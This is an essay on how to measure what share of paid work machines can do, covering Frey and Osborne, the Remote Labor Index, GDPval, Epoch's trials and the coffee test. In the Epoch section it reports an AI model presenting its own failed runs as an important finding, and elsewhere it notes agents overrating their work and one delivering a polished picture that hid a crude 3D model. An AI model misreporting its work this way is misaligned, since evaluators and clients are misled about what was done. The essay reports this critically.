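A plain count of occupations gives geographers the same weight as retail salespeople, although the United States has millions of salespeople and very few geographers. Weighting by employment corrects this, while weighting by wages would favour machines that do well-paid work. Either way, the scorer should fix the weights at a particular year, or the score will change whenever people change jobs.

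Doing a job "acceptably" could mean doing it as well as the typical worker, or only well enough that an employer would keep using the machine. The second is a lower standard and probably closer to the ordinary sense of the word. Average performance is also a poor guide in jobs where rare mistakes are serious. For example, a home health aide who does well on 99 visits but gives the wrong medicine on the hundredth would have a good average, but not an acceptable record.

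Nilsson's wording of the test sets no cost limit, so a robot that cleaned hotel rooms for $400 an hour would count. The economist Robin Hanson, quoted by the Foresight Institute, discusses a much stricter condition, in which machines do almost all jobs for less than a person needs to live on. A limit at the going wage would lie between the two and fit Nilsson's expectation that employers would switch to machines to save money.

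### Frey and Osborne's estimate

Scoring the test also requires someone to decide what machines can do. The best-known attempt is *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of jobs in the United States were at high risk of automation within ten to twenty years. They asked what technology could do, which is very close to Nilsson's revised question, and said they made no attempt to estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate.

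Two economists at the University of Melbourne took the method apart. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, describe four steps:

1. Frey and Osborne picked 70 occupations whose automatability they felt confident about. With a group of machine-learning experts at a workshop, they labelled each as fully automatable or not, after "eyeballing" descriptions of its tasks. The experts put 37 of them in the automatable group.
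2. They chose nine job characteristics from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, to represent three obstacles to automation: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence and social intelligence. They then fitted a statistical model that predicted the experts' labels from the nine characteristics.
3. They used the model to give all 702 occupations in their data a probability of automation.
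4. They counted every worker in an occupation with a probability of 0.7 or more as being at high risk.

The headline figure depends heavily on the cut-off for high risk. When Coelli and Borland repeated the count with a cut-off of 0.5, 64% of workers were at high risk. The share was 31% at 0.9 and 17% at 0.95. The cut-off is arbitrary, so a score calculated this way could be almost anything from a sixth to two thirds.

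The labels are also doubtful. The experts judged that machines could do everything that accountants and auditors do, although the official job description includes giving advice and the task list includes interviewing staff. Coelli and Borland thought AI couldn't interpret accounts either. Language models have since weakened that objection, but judging a job from a short description remains a poor method. Frey and Osborne also told the experts to assume that big data was available. Gathering information is a large part of many skilled jobs, and Coelli and Borland ask where the data would come from if the people who collect it were gone.

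Frey and Osborne believed that robots struggle with dexterity and cramped spaces, so jobs that demand a lot of either should have come out as less likely to be automated. But Coelli and Borland found that, across nearly all the occupations, jobs needing more dexterity had a higher predicted probability of automation. They trace this mainly to the experts' labels, since the problem remained under other statistical models.

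Coelli and Borland then compared Frey and Osborne's predictions with what happened to employment between 2013 and 2018. The high-risk occupations grew by about 7% and the others by about 11%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across the full set of probabilities, occupations with higher probabilities grew significantly more slowly. But that relation mostly disappeared when they took into account whether an occupation was routine and whether it was manual or mental, a classification economists had used for years. Routine office and sales jobs grew by about 1%, against 11% or 12% for other kinds of work. Personal care aides, whom Frey and Osborne had put at high risk, nearly doubled in number to more than two million.

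This is weaker evidence against Frey and Osborne than it seems. Employment depends on demand, wages and an ageing population as well as on technology, as Coelli and Borland acknowledge, and five years is only a short part of a forecast that runs to 2033. The growth in care aides could mean that the experts were wrong, or that a machine could do the work but nobody has bought it. Employment figures can't separate these explanations, and Nilsson moved to capability to avoid being misled by such figures.

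Melanie Arntz and colleagues used workers' reports of their tasks and concluded that only 9% of US jobs were at risk of automation. Coelli and Borland think most of the gap between this figure and higher estimates comes from the study's coarser data, which put occupations into 39 groups. Scholl and Hanson (2019), in *Testing The Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, compared expert predictions with reports of how automated 832 kinds of job had become since 1999. The predictions, together with pay and employment, explained only about 15% of the variation in those reports.

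### Vocational exams as a scoring method

In MIRI's post, Muehlhauser suggested scoring Nilsson's test by drawing up a standard list of economically important jobs, writing a vocational exam for each and counting how many exams a machine passes. His example was the American commercial driver's licence, which requires both a written exam and a driving exam.

This is an improvement because exams have published rules and pass marks, the examiner need not work for the developer, and the number of passes can rise year by year. Muehlhauser worried that the test is a bit "unfair", since probably no single person could pass a long list of such exams. But he thought unusually skilled people might pass nearly all of them if they had a lifetime to train for each, and that a machine that never sleeps and forgets almost nothing could train much faster.

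A more serious problem is that a pass means less when the candidate is a machine. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist writing for the OECD, points out that examiners can assume human candidates share the basic features of human intelligence. A driving examiner can test someone for an hour or two without checking whether she would recognise a mattress on the motorway, because any person taking the test could. Similarly, OpenAI reported in 2023 that its model GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, but it could not have worked unsupervised as a lawyer at a law firm.

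Exams also cover jobs unevenly. Marriage counselors in the United States need a licence, but nobody licenses dishwashers or hand packers. Somebody would have to invent exams for much of Nilsson's list, and a total based on existing exams would favour machines that are good at written questions. Where licences do exist, they often also require supervised practice, which suggests that licensing boards don't regard an exam as enough.

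The OECD has instead asked experts to rate how well AI would do on realistic tasks. *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* describes a trial that used 13 occupational tasks, with materials of varying length and detail. In September 2022 the organisers reused the tasks but asked for ratings against a set of specified capabilities, hoping this would help the experts look past the details of the particular workplace. Such ratings cover jobs that have no exam, but they are still predictions by people who have not watched a machine do the work.

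A work trial would be more convincing. The organisers could draw jobs at random after the developer had finished the system, give it the training a new employee would get, and let an employer decide at the end whether to keep the system. The random draw would also let them estimate the score's precision. If a machine could do half of all jobs, a sample of 22 would give a score anywhere from about 30% to 70%, and getting within five points would take roughly 400 jobs.

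In 1996 Nilsson had posed a similar challenge for a single job, running errands in an ordinary office building not adapted for robots. The robot had to do, or learn to do, any task that people could reasonably expect of a machine with its sensors and limbs, and it had to work for a year without returning to the factory for reprogramming. He thought its builders could not foresee every request, so it would have to plan and learn for itself. Testing 400 jobs under the same rules would take 400 employers and a year of work in each job, which helps explain why researchers who measure paid work now mostly use single projects.

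## How much paid work machines can do in 2026

Nobody has run a work trial of 400 jobs, or even of Nilsson's 22. Each available measurement covers part of his fraction: how automated existing jobs have become, how often an AI agent can replace a freelancer on a single project, how well models do on samples of office work, and which physical tasks robots can do.

### Two decades of expert ratings

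Scholl and Hanson compiled the series with the widest coverage, 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of American job were between 1999 and 2019. That is fewer than two reports per job, so the series can show broad patterns but not the history of a single occupation.

Scholl and Hanson asked whether the automation revolution that experts and politicians were predicting had already begun. In *Automation*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that most revolutions grow out of earlier trends, so this one should be visible in recent data. If a new kind of technology was taking over work, the amount and pace of automation should have changed, along with the kinds of job that became more automated.

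Scholl and Hanson compared the automation ratings with 251 job features from the O*NET database, and the best 25 features together explained about 55% of the variation. Those features make sense in terms of traditional automation, and they stayed the same throughout the period, while the jobs themselves became more suitable for automation. Hanson also saw no net change in the overall level of automation, but he conceded in Overcoming Bias' *No Recent Automation Revolution* that changing language habits might be hiding one. An expert in 2019 may have called an office "moderately automated" when an expert in 1999 would have called the same office highly automated.

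The series can understate Nilsson's fraction because the experts rated jobs that people still held. A job that machines took over completely would drop off the list, which could even lower the average rating. The ratings also describe automation that employers had already paid for, whereas Nilsson eventually asked what machines could do. They stop in 2019, before anyone sold language models that could draft a contract or write a program, so they are a useful baseline for the 2020s but not evidence about that decade.

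### How the Remote Labor Index works

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) is the closest thing to Nilsson's fraction for work on a computer. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built it from projects that freelancers had already completed. An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer, and human judges compare the results. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the judges find the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

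To choose projects for *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) began with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and dropped those that did not suit a standard test. The excluded work included physical jobs, such as local photography; work that took too long to assess, such as improving a website's position in search results; and work that was hard to inspect in a web browser, such as back-end software. This left 43 categories.

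The team then recruited 358 experienced freelancers, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours on Upwork, and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. This produced 550 projects. The team removed those that required contact with other people, used file formats that the judges could not open, or lacked materials, and added some work from elsewhere. The final set has 240 projects in 23 categories, including architectural drawings, product animations, music, games and data analysis. A typical project is much larger than a task in earlier benchmarks. The freelancers reported spending a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9 hours on each project, and the median price was $200.

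Leaving out tutoring and customer service probably raises the automation rate, because that work depends on conversation with a client, which an agent working from a fixed brief never has. Leaving out back-end software probably lowers it, since programming is one of the things language models do best. The rate therefore describes 240 projects from the more visual end of the freelance market, and nobody knows how much it would change if the index covered all 64 categories.

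### Judging the projects

The judges ask whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as the commissioned work. They score it 1 if not, 2 if it satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's work, and 3 if it is also better overall. The automation rate is the share of projects that score 2 or 3. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project, but found that a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional.

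Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the page with the official scores, reports a 94.4% agreement rate among judges, with three people assessing each project and the majority deciding. Two judges who each passed 3% of projects at random would still agree on about 94% of them, because both would fail nearly everything. The agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that judges would pick out the same few successes, and a score near zero depends on those successes.

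Jones (2025) reported in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* that the first panel had 40 judges. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has since labeled the benchmark "Not enough info" in its review, *Remote Labor Index*. Epoch uses this label when it can't decide whether to mark a benchmark as verified or flawed.

The index also has a finer measure for comparing agents. Judges look at two AI results for the same project and choose the one that comes closer to completing it. These choices are converted into an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players, with the human professional fixed at 1,000. A 400-point lead corresponds to ten-to-one odds of being chosen. Elo ratings kept rising with newer models while the automation rate was still close to zero, so the index met Cohen's demand for a measure that shows progress before a machine passes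 the test.

### From 2.5% to about 16%

In October 2025 the best agent, a commercial product called Manus, automated 2.5% of the projects. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, that figure covered 218 of the 240 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the tests were complete. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 remaining projects, its rate would have been 14.6%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and the leaderboard both now give 15.8%.

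The table lists the highest scores over time. The published percentages fit whole numbers of projects out of 240, from which the last column follows. (Mazeika and colleagues had planned to use only the 230 projects they keep private, so the 10 public ones seem to count as well.)

| Agent | Set-up | Automation rate | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | the company's own product | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | improved in-house software | 3.75% | 9 |
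| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Cowork | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex with a critic | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code with a critic | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code with a critic | 15.8% | 38 |

Scale Labs gives no confidence intervals. If the 240 projects were a random sample of similar work, a score of 38 projects would be compatible with a true rate between about 12% and 21%, and a score of 6 projects with one between about 1% and 5%. The improvement since 2025 is far too large to be luck, but the four-project difference between Manus and Opus 4.6 could be. The three models from July 2026 are the newest on the leaderboard, which has no score for GPT-6 Astra.

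It is harder to judge how much of the rise came from better models, because the testers also improved the agents' working conditions. They originally allowed at most $30 of computing per project. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, Epoch AI, 2026) reports that models running in the testers' own software also had only an hour and few of the programs they needed. The testers extended the time limit and installed more programs before they tested Opus 4.5, which still scored under 4%.

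For the July tests, each agent had:

- a Linux computer with more than 30 professional programs, which it could operate by looking at the screen, clicking and typing
- up to 24 hours per project, and a powerful graphics processor where the work required one
- a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose developer charges more for the same amount of text
- a second AI agent that played a demanding client, inspected the work and sent it back for revision until it was satisfied or the money ran out

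The Center for AI Safety added the critic because agents tend to overrate their own work, and reports that it improved results. Neither the Center nor Scale Labs seems to have published scores for an older model in the new set-up, which would separate the effect of the set-up from that of newer models. The three newest models are easier to compare. Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 with almost the same tools, though with three times the budget. The Center says it chose the budgets so that few projects would hit the limit, and plans to study the effect of spending more.

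A generous set-up is the right choice for a test of capability, which is what Nilsson wanted. It is less informative about whether a client would use the agent, given that half of the projects originally cost $200 or less. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also measure the saving a client could make by giving each project to whoever does it more cheaply. If $H_p$ is the human price for project $p$ and $A_p$ is the agent's cost, which they set to infinity when the agent fails, then

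$$\text{saving} = 1 - \frac{\sum_p \min(H_p, A_p)}{\sum_p H_p}$$

If people would charge $100, $200 and $700 for three projects, and an agent spends $50 on each but succeeds only on the cheapest, its automation rate is 33%. The saving is only 5%, because the client still pays people $900 for the other two. The formula also ignores the $100 that the agent spent on the two failures. Including it brings the total to $1,050, so the client would lose money compared with paying people $1,000 for all three, and someone also has to check the agent's results. A client could avoid much of this waste by learning which kinds of project to give the agent.

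### What the agents get wrong, and why AI can't yet judge them

In the first round, Scale Labs found that 45.6% of failed projects had poor quality, often at the level of a child's drawing, and 35.7% were incomplete, for example because a video stopped early. Another 17.6% had corrupt or wrong files, and 14.8% contained inconsistencies, such as a house that changed shape between two views. Some projects failed in more than one way. Most successes were in sound editing, logos and advertising images, report writing and data collection.

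Newer models make subtler mistakes. One brief asked for a client's engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. Fable 5 produced a much better ring than earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone looked careless on close inspection. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. According to the Center for AI Safety, none of the three Fable 5 examples it published would pass as finished work.

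Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center built an AI judge that opens both sets of files in the appropriate programs and assesses whether a client would accept the AI's work. The Center adjusted the judge's threshold until its acceptance rate for four earlier agents matched the combined human rate of 3.3%, then tested it on two models the judge had never assessed.

| Model | Human judges | AI judge |
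|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models almost exactly as people did but overstated their success by a factor of two or three. The Center explains that judging a project requires skilful use of the same software as doing it, which is what current agents do worst. To notice GPT-5.5's trick, for instance, a judge has to open the 3D project and inspect the geometry. An AI judge can therefore help track relative progress, but anyone who quotes an automation rate should check that it came from human judges. The agents' own critics share the AI judge's weakness and presumably miss many of the same faults.

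When the Center grouped the RLI's freelance projects by the hours that freelancers had spent on them, the models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. This conflicts with the assumption behind METR's time horizons that tasks become harder for AI as they take people longer. Transcribing a piece of music is quick for a professional, but the models still can't do it, while they can finish some digital art or code in minutes that would take a person hours. A horizon of 12 hours in software engineering therefore does not imply that an agent can do half of all 12-hour jobs on Upwork.

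### GDPval and APEX-Agents

Machines do far better on a different sample of work, GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025. It covers 44 occupations in which people do much of the work on a computer, drawn from the nine industries that contribute most to the gross domestic product of the United States. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, and a task takes a professional about seven hours on average. In one, an account manager at a maker of medical equipment prepares a price quotation from a spreadsheet. Other experts compare the model's answer with a professional's and choose the one they prefer, or call a tie.

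In February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro led GDPval with 74%, counting the 60% of comparisons in which the experts preferred its work and the 14% they called ties. Brand and Burnham thought that Claude Opus 4.6 might do better still, because it had beaten GPT-5.2 in another company's version of the test. The non-Pro GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval at its highest reasoning setting, but 2.5% on the RLI at a medium setting.

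The gap must come largely from the kind of work, since the same model appears close to replacing professionals on GDPval and nowhere near it on RLI. Most GDPval tasks call for research and writing and usually produce a document or a spreadsheet, while most RLI projects call for images, sound or 3D models. The gap may also be partly due to the more polished work that paying clients expect. Measuring Nilsson's fraction would require a test that includes both kinds of work in the proportions they have in the economy, which neither benchmark does.

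APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, covers only three well-paid roles: investment banking analyst, management consultant and corporate lawyer. Experts wrote its 480 tasks, which take people about two hours on average, and used language models to help make them harder. Each task comes with a folder of files, some of them irrelevant, such as another client's documents. An AI judge compares the answer with a list of facts. This is more reliable than using an AI to judge 3D models, because the facts are fairly objective. Opus 4.6 had the best score in February 2026, at 30%.

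Scores on both tests depend on details that have little to do with ability. Mercor gives a model 79 tools to manage, which Brand and Burnham suspect holds back models that would do better by writing code. In GDPval, about 5% of tasks assume a date that has since passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can now look up what happened. Critics have also questioned the human judges. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, experts agreed with one another on only 71% of a reference set. These problems make a difference of a few points between models weak evidence of progress.

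### Are the tasks too tidy?

Brand and Burnham doubt that even a perfect score on the RLI, GDPval or APEX-Agents would mean that machines could do the jobs. All three give the model one written instruction and take one result. Real clients and managers change their minds, leave things out and give feedback, and part of an employee's skill is finding out what they want. GDPval and the RLI also supply exactly the information the task needs. APEX-Agents adds some irrelevant material, but none of the three requires the worker to know a company's policies, plans or habits.

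Brand and Burnham conclude that high scores would change how people work without replacing them. They expect AI with higher scores to be more useful as an assistant on separate tasks, rather than as a drop-in replacement for an employee. Programmers' work has already changed in this way, and they now spend less time writing code and more time planning, delegating and checking it.

The argument is weaker for the RLI than for the other two, as they partly recognise. Freelancers do work from short briefs with little background, so an agent that completed every project would come close to replacing those freelancers, although someone would still have to write the briefs. The argument also concerns whole jobs, but a firm can cut staff without automating any job entirely, as in the example of the ten clerks.

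Two benchmarks from later in 2026 test the objection by making the model search for the information it needs. AA-Briefcase, by Artificial Analysis, contains 91 tasks from projects that last several weeks, with thousands of messages, emails, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the top-scoring model, Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks. Weaker models overlooked files or produced unusable results, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that required combining several sources.

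SemiAnalysis released the GDPx benchmark in November. It covers eleven fields, with a default limit of eight hours per task. The best model completed 12% of the tasks, and nearly every model scored 0% in finance and law. One finance task simulates a fund's purchase of about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the model must find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files. Under30CEO reports that safety filters in some models lowered their scores on security, biology and alignment tasks, so the 12% may understate what the models can do without the filters.

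Messy files don't explain the whole difference between 74% on GDPval and 3% on AA-Briefcase. The tests use different tasks, and GDPval counts a tie as a success, whereas AA-Briefcase requires the model to meet every criterion. But the types of error are consistent with Brand and Burnham's argument. On AA-Briefcase, the strongest models failed mainly at collecting and connecting information, which was already done for them in GDPval's tasks.

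### Epoch's trial on its own staff's work

Epoch AI also tested models on its own employees' tasks. In a first, small trial, its researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three tasks that people at Epoch had done, mostly from his own work. The agents failed all three, but he predicted that they would succeed by the end of the decade.

The larger trial, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarise in *The Epoch Brief*, appeared in October 2026. It gave six leading models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt per task and no human help. This is close to the work trial Nilsson's test seems to need, except that each model did separate tasks for one employer and didn't hold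 a job.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led with an average score of 65%, meaning that their work met 65% of the criteria that a human employee's work would have to meet. Only a score of 100% would justify handing a task over to a model. Epoch would have rejected or returned every result if a member of staff had submitted it, so the leaders scored zero out of 11 by Nilsson's standard of acceptable performance.

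The models may have met the easier criteria first, so the 65% doesn't mean they are two thirds of the way to automation. Hong and colleagues give an example from research design. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Someone who checked only whether it had run an experiment and reported a result would have given it good marks.

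Models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst on work that required picking up a pattern from examples or exercising judgment. In graphic design, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's style but still drew a chart crammed with information, while Epoch's own designer drew a simple one.

Hong and colleagues also removed one basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt. Epoch now automates part of that step. Removing the task is reasonable for a benchmark meant to measure what machines still can't do, but it leaves the clearest success out of the average. A scorer of Nilsson's fraction would have to keep such tasks on the list so that they still counted once machines could do them.

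Eleven tasks at one research organisation are a small and unusual sample, and Epoch both set the standards and marked the work. But Epoch doesn't sell any of the models, and the people who set the standards knew what they would accept from a colleague. The result has held up with newer models so far. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (dated 17 November 2026 in Epoch AI's *Publications*), Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others, and none met the standard for employees.

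In all these trials, someone else decides what needs doing, whereas an AI agent has to decide for itself in experiments where it runs a shop for weeks. Running a shop is also the subject of Suleyman's test.

### What robots can do, and at what price

Benchmarks of remote work leave out most of Nilsson's list. The broadest estimate for physical work is Anthropic's study *What work can robots do?*, published on 30 September 2026. It is based on about 19,000 tasks in about 900 occupations, according to Dagens PS's *Robotar kan ta över fler arbetsuppgifter*. Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to help rate what today's robots can do.

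The ratings run from E0 to E3 and depend on how much the surroundings have to suit the robot. E0 means no current robot can do the task. E1 means a robot can do it only in a place built for the purpose, such as an assembly line. E3 means a robot can do it in an unstructured place, such as a public street. An occupation's index combines the ratings of its tasks. Taxi drivers have the highest index, at 2.2, and most other occupations near the top also involve operating vehicles.

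El Español's *El muro de los costes* (2026) reports that 46% of the hours Americans work go to physical tasks, and that robots can do 74% of this physical work, or about 34% of all work. Robots can do 49.8% of physical tasks only in purpose-built settings (E1) and about 24% in less controlled surroundings, and they can't do the remaining 26.3% (E0). The setting can matter more than the movements a job requires. Dagens PS contrasts a warehouse designed for robots with a shop where a robot has to refill the shelves, although both jobs consist of moving goods.

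The study also estimates the combined effect of language models and robots. According to El Español, language models alone expose about 50% of the tasks in the economy, and adding robots raises this to 81%. In transport and logistics, the figure rises from less than 15% to about 90%. However, an exposed task isn't necessarily one that machines can do without people. An earlier Anthropic study of jobs counted a task as fully exposed if a language model could help someone do it in half the time. If the 81% uses a similar measure for language models, a large share of it consists of tasks that people would still do, but faster, so it can't be used as an estimate of Nilsson's fraction.

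There are several reasons to treat the 74% with caution. Anthropic sells AI models and benefits when people think they are capable, though it also published very unfavourable cost figures, which suggests the estimate is not simply marketing. The method resembles Frey and Osborne's, with a language model replacing some of the experts, and a rater who works from descriptions may not know whether a robot succeeds half the time or 999 times in 1,000. The figure also combines the abilities of many separate machines, which is the more generous way to score Nilsson's test.

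Epoch AI reviewed robots that handle objects and found that most demonstrations use a robot trained for a specific task in a specific setting. It concluded that nobody should assume such a robot would work elsewhere unless its makers show that it does. Robots are also typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, though they can partly make up for this by working longer. A robot that runs 20 hours a day does almost seven hours of human work, close to a full shift, if it is three times slower than a person, but only two hours if it is ten times slower.

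Robots are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of the work, which El Español gives as a share of tasks and Dagens PS as a share of total working time. The main example is packing by hand, where a robot costs $45,400 a year and a worker $49,000. For welders, cleaners and dishwashers, automation costs between 3.8 and almost 6 times as much as employing people. One reason is that the robot does only part of the job. Welding robots need other equipment for the work around the weld, and cleaning robots handle only some steps and are often slow.

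According to El Español, equipment costs have historically fallen by 3% a year. If a robot's whole cost fell at that rate and wages stayed the same, a robot that now costs 3.8 times as much as a worker would break even after about 44 years, and one that costs 6 times as much after about 59. Faster progress in software could shorten this considerably, because a more versatile robot would do more of each job and need less special equipment. Nilsson set no cost limit for his test. If it counted only robots that cost no more than the going wage, the share of all work that robots can do would fall from about 34% to 0.3%.

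### Eight jobs from Nilsson's list

The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption* describes "observed exposure", a measure of the work people already hand over to AI. It draws on real conversations with Claude and gives more weight to fully automated use. Computer programmers ranked first among all occupations, with 75% of their tasks covered. Across computing and mathematics, Anthropic found that Claude covered 33% of tasks, although language models could in theory speed up 94%. The data leave out other companies' models. They may also overstate or understate what Claude can do, since people may use it for tasks it does badly or avoid it for tasks it does well.

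The table covers eight of the 22 sample jobs in Nilsson's lecture slides. No measurement so far has tested a machine in a whole job, so the evidence concerns parts of each job or work close to it. Evidence may well exist for the jobs marked "Not researched".

| Job | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Computer programmer | The Decoder gives 75% of tasks covered by observed use of Claude | Use is not ability, and people may direct and correct the work |
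| Paralegal | Under30CEO gives 0% for nearly every model on the legal tasks of GDPx | Those tasks are not specific to paralegals, whose routine work may be easier |
| Financial examiner | Under30CEO gives 0% for nearly every model on the finance tasks of GDPx | The known example is a company purchase, not the inspection of a bank |
| Proofreader | Not researched | |
| Hand packer and packager | El Español gives $45,400 a year for a robot against $49,000 for a worker | The robot may need a specially arranged workplace |
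| Dishwasher | El Español puts automation at 3.8 to almost 6 times the cost of a person | A trial in an ordinary restaurant kitchen |
| Maid and housekeeping cleaner | The same cost range applies to cleaners, and Dagens PS reports that robots are often slower and do only some steps | A trial of the whole job, with beds, bathrooms and other people's belongings |
| Home health aide | Dagens PS reports that the need for dexterity, touch and human contact limits robots in care work | Any score for this job in particular |

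## The coffee test: a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen

Making coffee in a stranger's house is a small part of the housekeeper's job on Nilsson's list, and Adams and colleagues describe it as a special case of his employment test. Most of the paid work that researchers have measured so far is done on a computer, but this task needs a body and takes place in the kind of unstructured setting that gets the top score on Anthropic's scale for robots.

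The coffee test comes from remarks Steve Wozniak made without intending to propose a test. According to MIRI, he predicted in a July 2007 PC World interview, "Three Minutes with Steve Wozniak", that no robot would ever manage to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. On another occasion, Assembly Magazine reports, he challenged an entrepreneur to build a robot that could walk into Wozniak's house in Silicon Valley and brew a perfect cup. The second version is easier in one way, because a developer could study Wozniak's kitchen beforehand, much as Google mapped the roads for its driverless cars.

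Adams and colleagues turned the doubt into a procedure they called the Wozniak test. They thought the task was hard enough to serve as the equivalent of the Turing test for a machine with a body.

### The protocol

The test has five stages:

1. The testers put the robot at the door of a typical house or apartment. It must find the doorbell or knocker, or simply knock.
2. When the householder answers, the robot explains itself and goes in once the householder invites it.
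3. It finds the kitchen, then the coffee and whatever equipment the household uses.
4. It makes coffee to the householder's taste.
5. It serves the coffee in another room.

The householder has agreed to host the test but has no other connection with the team and no special knowledge of AI or robotics. This makes it harder for the developer to arrange a convenient kitchen, and the robot must make itself understood to someone who has never learned how to talk to robots. The robot may ask questions, and in practice it has to ask how the householder takes their coffee, but nobody may physically help it.

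Adams and colleagues list the abilities the test requires. The robot needs vision to get around and follow a gesture when the householder says the coffee is in "that cabinet over there". It has to pour from an unfamiliar pot into an unfamiliar cup, probably correcting its movements as it goes. It must also plan at every level, from the path of its arm to the order of the brewing steps. They considered coordinating these abilities the real advance. In ordinary robotics research, someone has already defined the task and set up the equipment, but here the robot "has to find the problems as well as to solve them".

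People often quote a much shorter version, in which a machine must "go into an average American house and figure out how to make coffee", including finding the coffee machine and working out its buttons. MIRI takes this version from another text by Ben Goertzel, who co-wrote the 2012 paper, and colleagues. It has no householder, conversation, preferences or other rooms. A robot could pass it by brewing one pot in an empty house, which is only part of the full protocol.

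### Why cheating should be expensive

Adams and colleagues thought the test would be extremely difficult to cheat. Developers might store a database of every coffeemaker ever manufactured, but programming the arm movements for each one in advance would be too expensive, because kitchens also differ in worktop layout and in the containers and dispensers for the coffee. The only reasonably economical approach would be to build a robot that learns, and such a robot could learn other household chores too.

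They compared it with a child. Most 10-year-olds can make coffee reliably with a little experience. After a week of demonstrations and practice in various homes with various methods, a 10-year-old could do it in the vast majority of homes.

The argument rules out a robot with a fixed script, but some kitchens need much less skill than others. If the householder drinks instant coffee, the robot needs only a jar, a spoon, a mug and a kettle. If there is a pod machine, it mostly has to insert a capsule and press a button. A developer who chose the test houses could pick only kitchens like these and avoid any with a stovetop pot or beans that need grinding.

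### What the protocol leaves open

The coffee test has a clearer task than most of the tests described so far, but judges could still disagree about how to score a robot when something ordinary goes wrong. If the household has run out of coffee, a sensible guest would say so and perhaps offer to make tea, but nobody has decided whether a robot that did this would pass. The test also doesn't define a "typical" house. A robot on wheels might manage every apartment on one floor and fail in every house with a step at the door.

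The rules on help have two gaps. They set no limit on questions, so a householder could talk the robot through every movement and supply most of the common sense that the test is meant to measure. They also don't mention remote control. A person steering the robot from another building would never touch it or the coffee, but a success would be little evidence of the machine's own ability.

The test has no time limit, although robots are usually much slower than people. Rivière and Denain (2026) point out in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI, that slowness matters less in a home, where the owner can do something else in the meantime. If a person needs ten minutes to make coffee, a robot ten times slower would take an hour and forty minutes, and the coffee would be cold if the robot was slow after brewing it. The householder presumably decides whether the coffee is to their taste,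 but Adams and colleagues don't say who judges the rest of the test, and a polite householder may be lenient.

The biggest omission is that the protocol states no number of houses and no pass mark. Suppose a robot succeeds in a randomly chosen house with probability $p$. It then succeeds in all of $n$ houses with probability $p^n$. At 95% confidence, testers can rule out any value of $p$ that would make such a perfect record less than 5% likely. The lowest rate they can't rule out is therefore

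$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

The formula gives 5% for one success in one house and just over 90% for 30 successes in 30 houses. A robot that fails in 19 houses out of 20 still has a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding on its first attempt, so a video of one success is weak evidence that the robot is reliable.

A strict rule has a drawback too, because a good robot will sometimes fail it by bad luck. The last column of the table gives the chance that a robot with a true success rate of 95% would match or beat the result in the first column.

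| Result | Lowest true success rate compatible with it | Chance that a 95% robot does at least this well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 house out of 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 10 out of 10 | 74% | 60% |
| 29 out of 30 | 85% | 55% |
| 30 out of 30 | 90% | 21% |
| 96 out of 100 | 91% | 44% |

If "the vast majority of homes" means at least 90%, a perfect record in 30 homes would be enough evidence, but a robot that works in 95% of homes would fail that test almost four times in five. Testing in 100 homes and allowing four failures gives the same assurance and would fail good robots less often. Testers could also send some 10-year-olds to the same homes and use their score as the pass mark.

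These figures hold only for houses chosen at random. Thirty successes in houses that the developer picked, or in the same house, are very weak evidence of how the robot would do in an unfamiliar kitchen.

### Coffee in one kitchen

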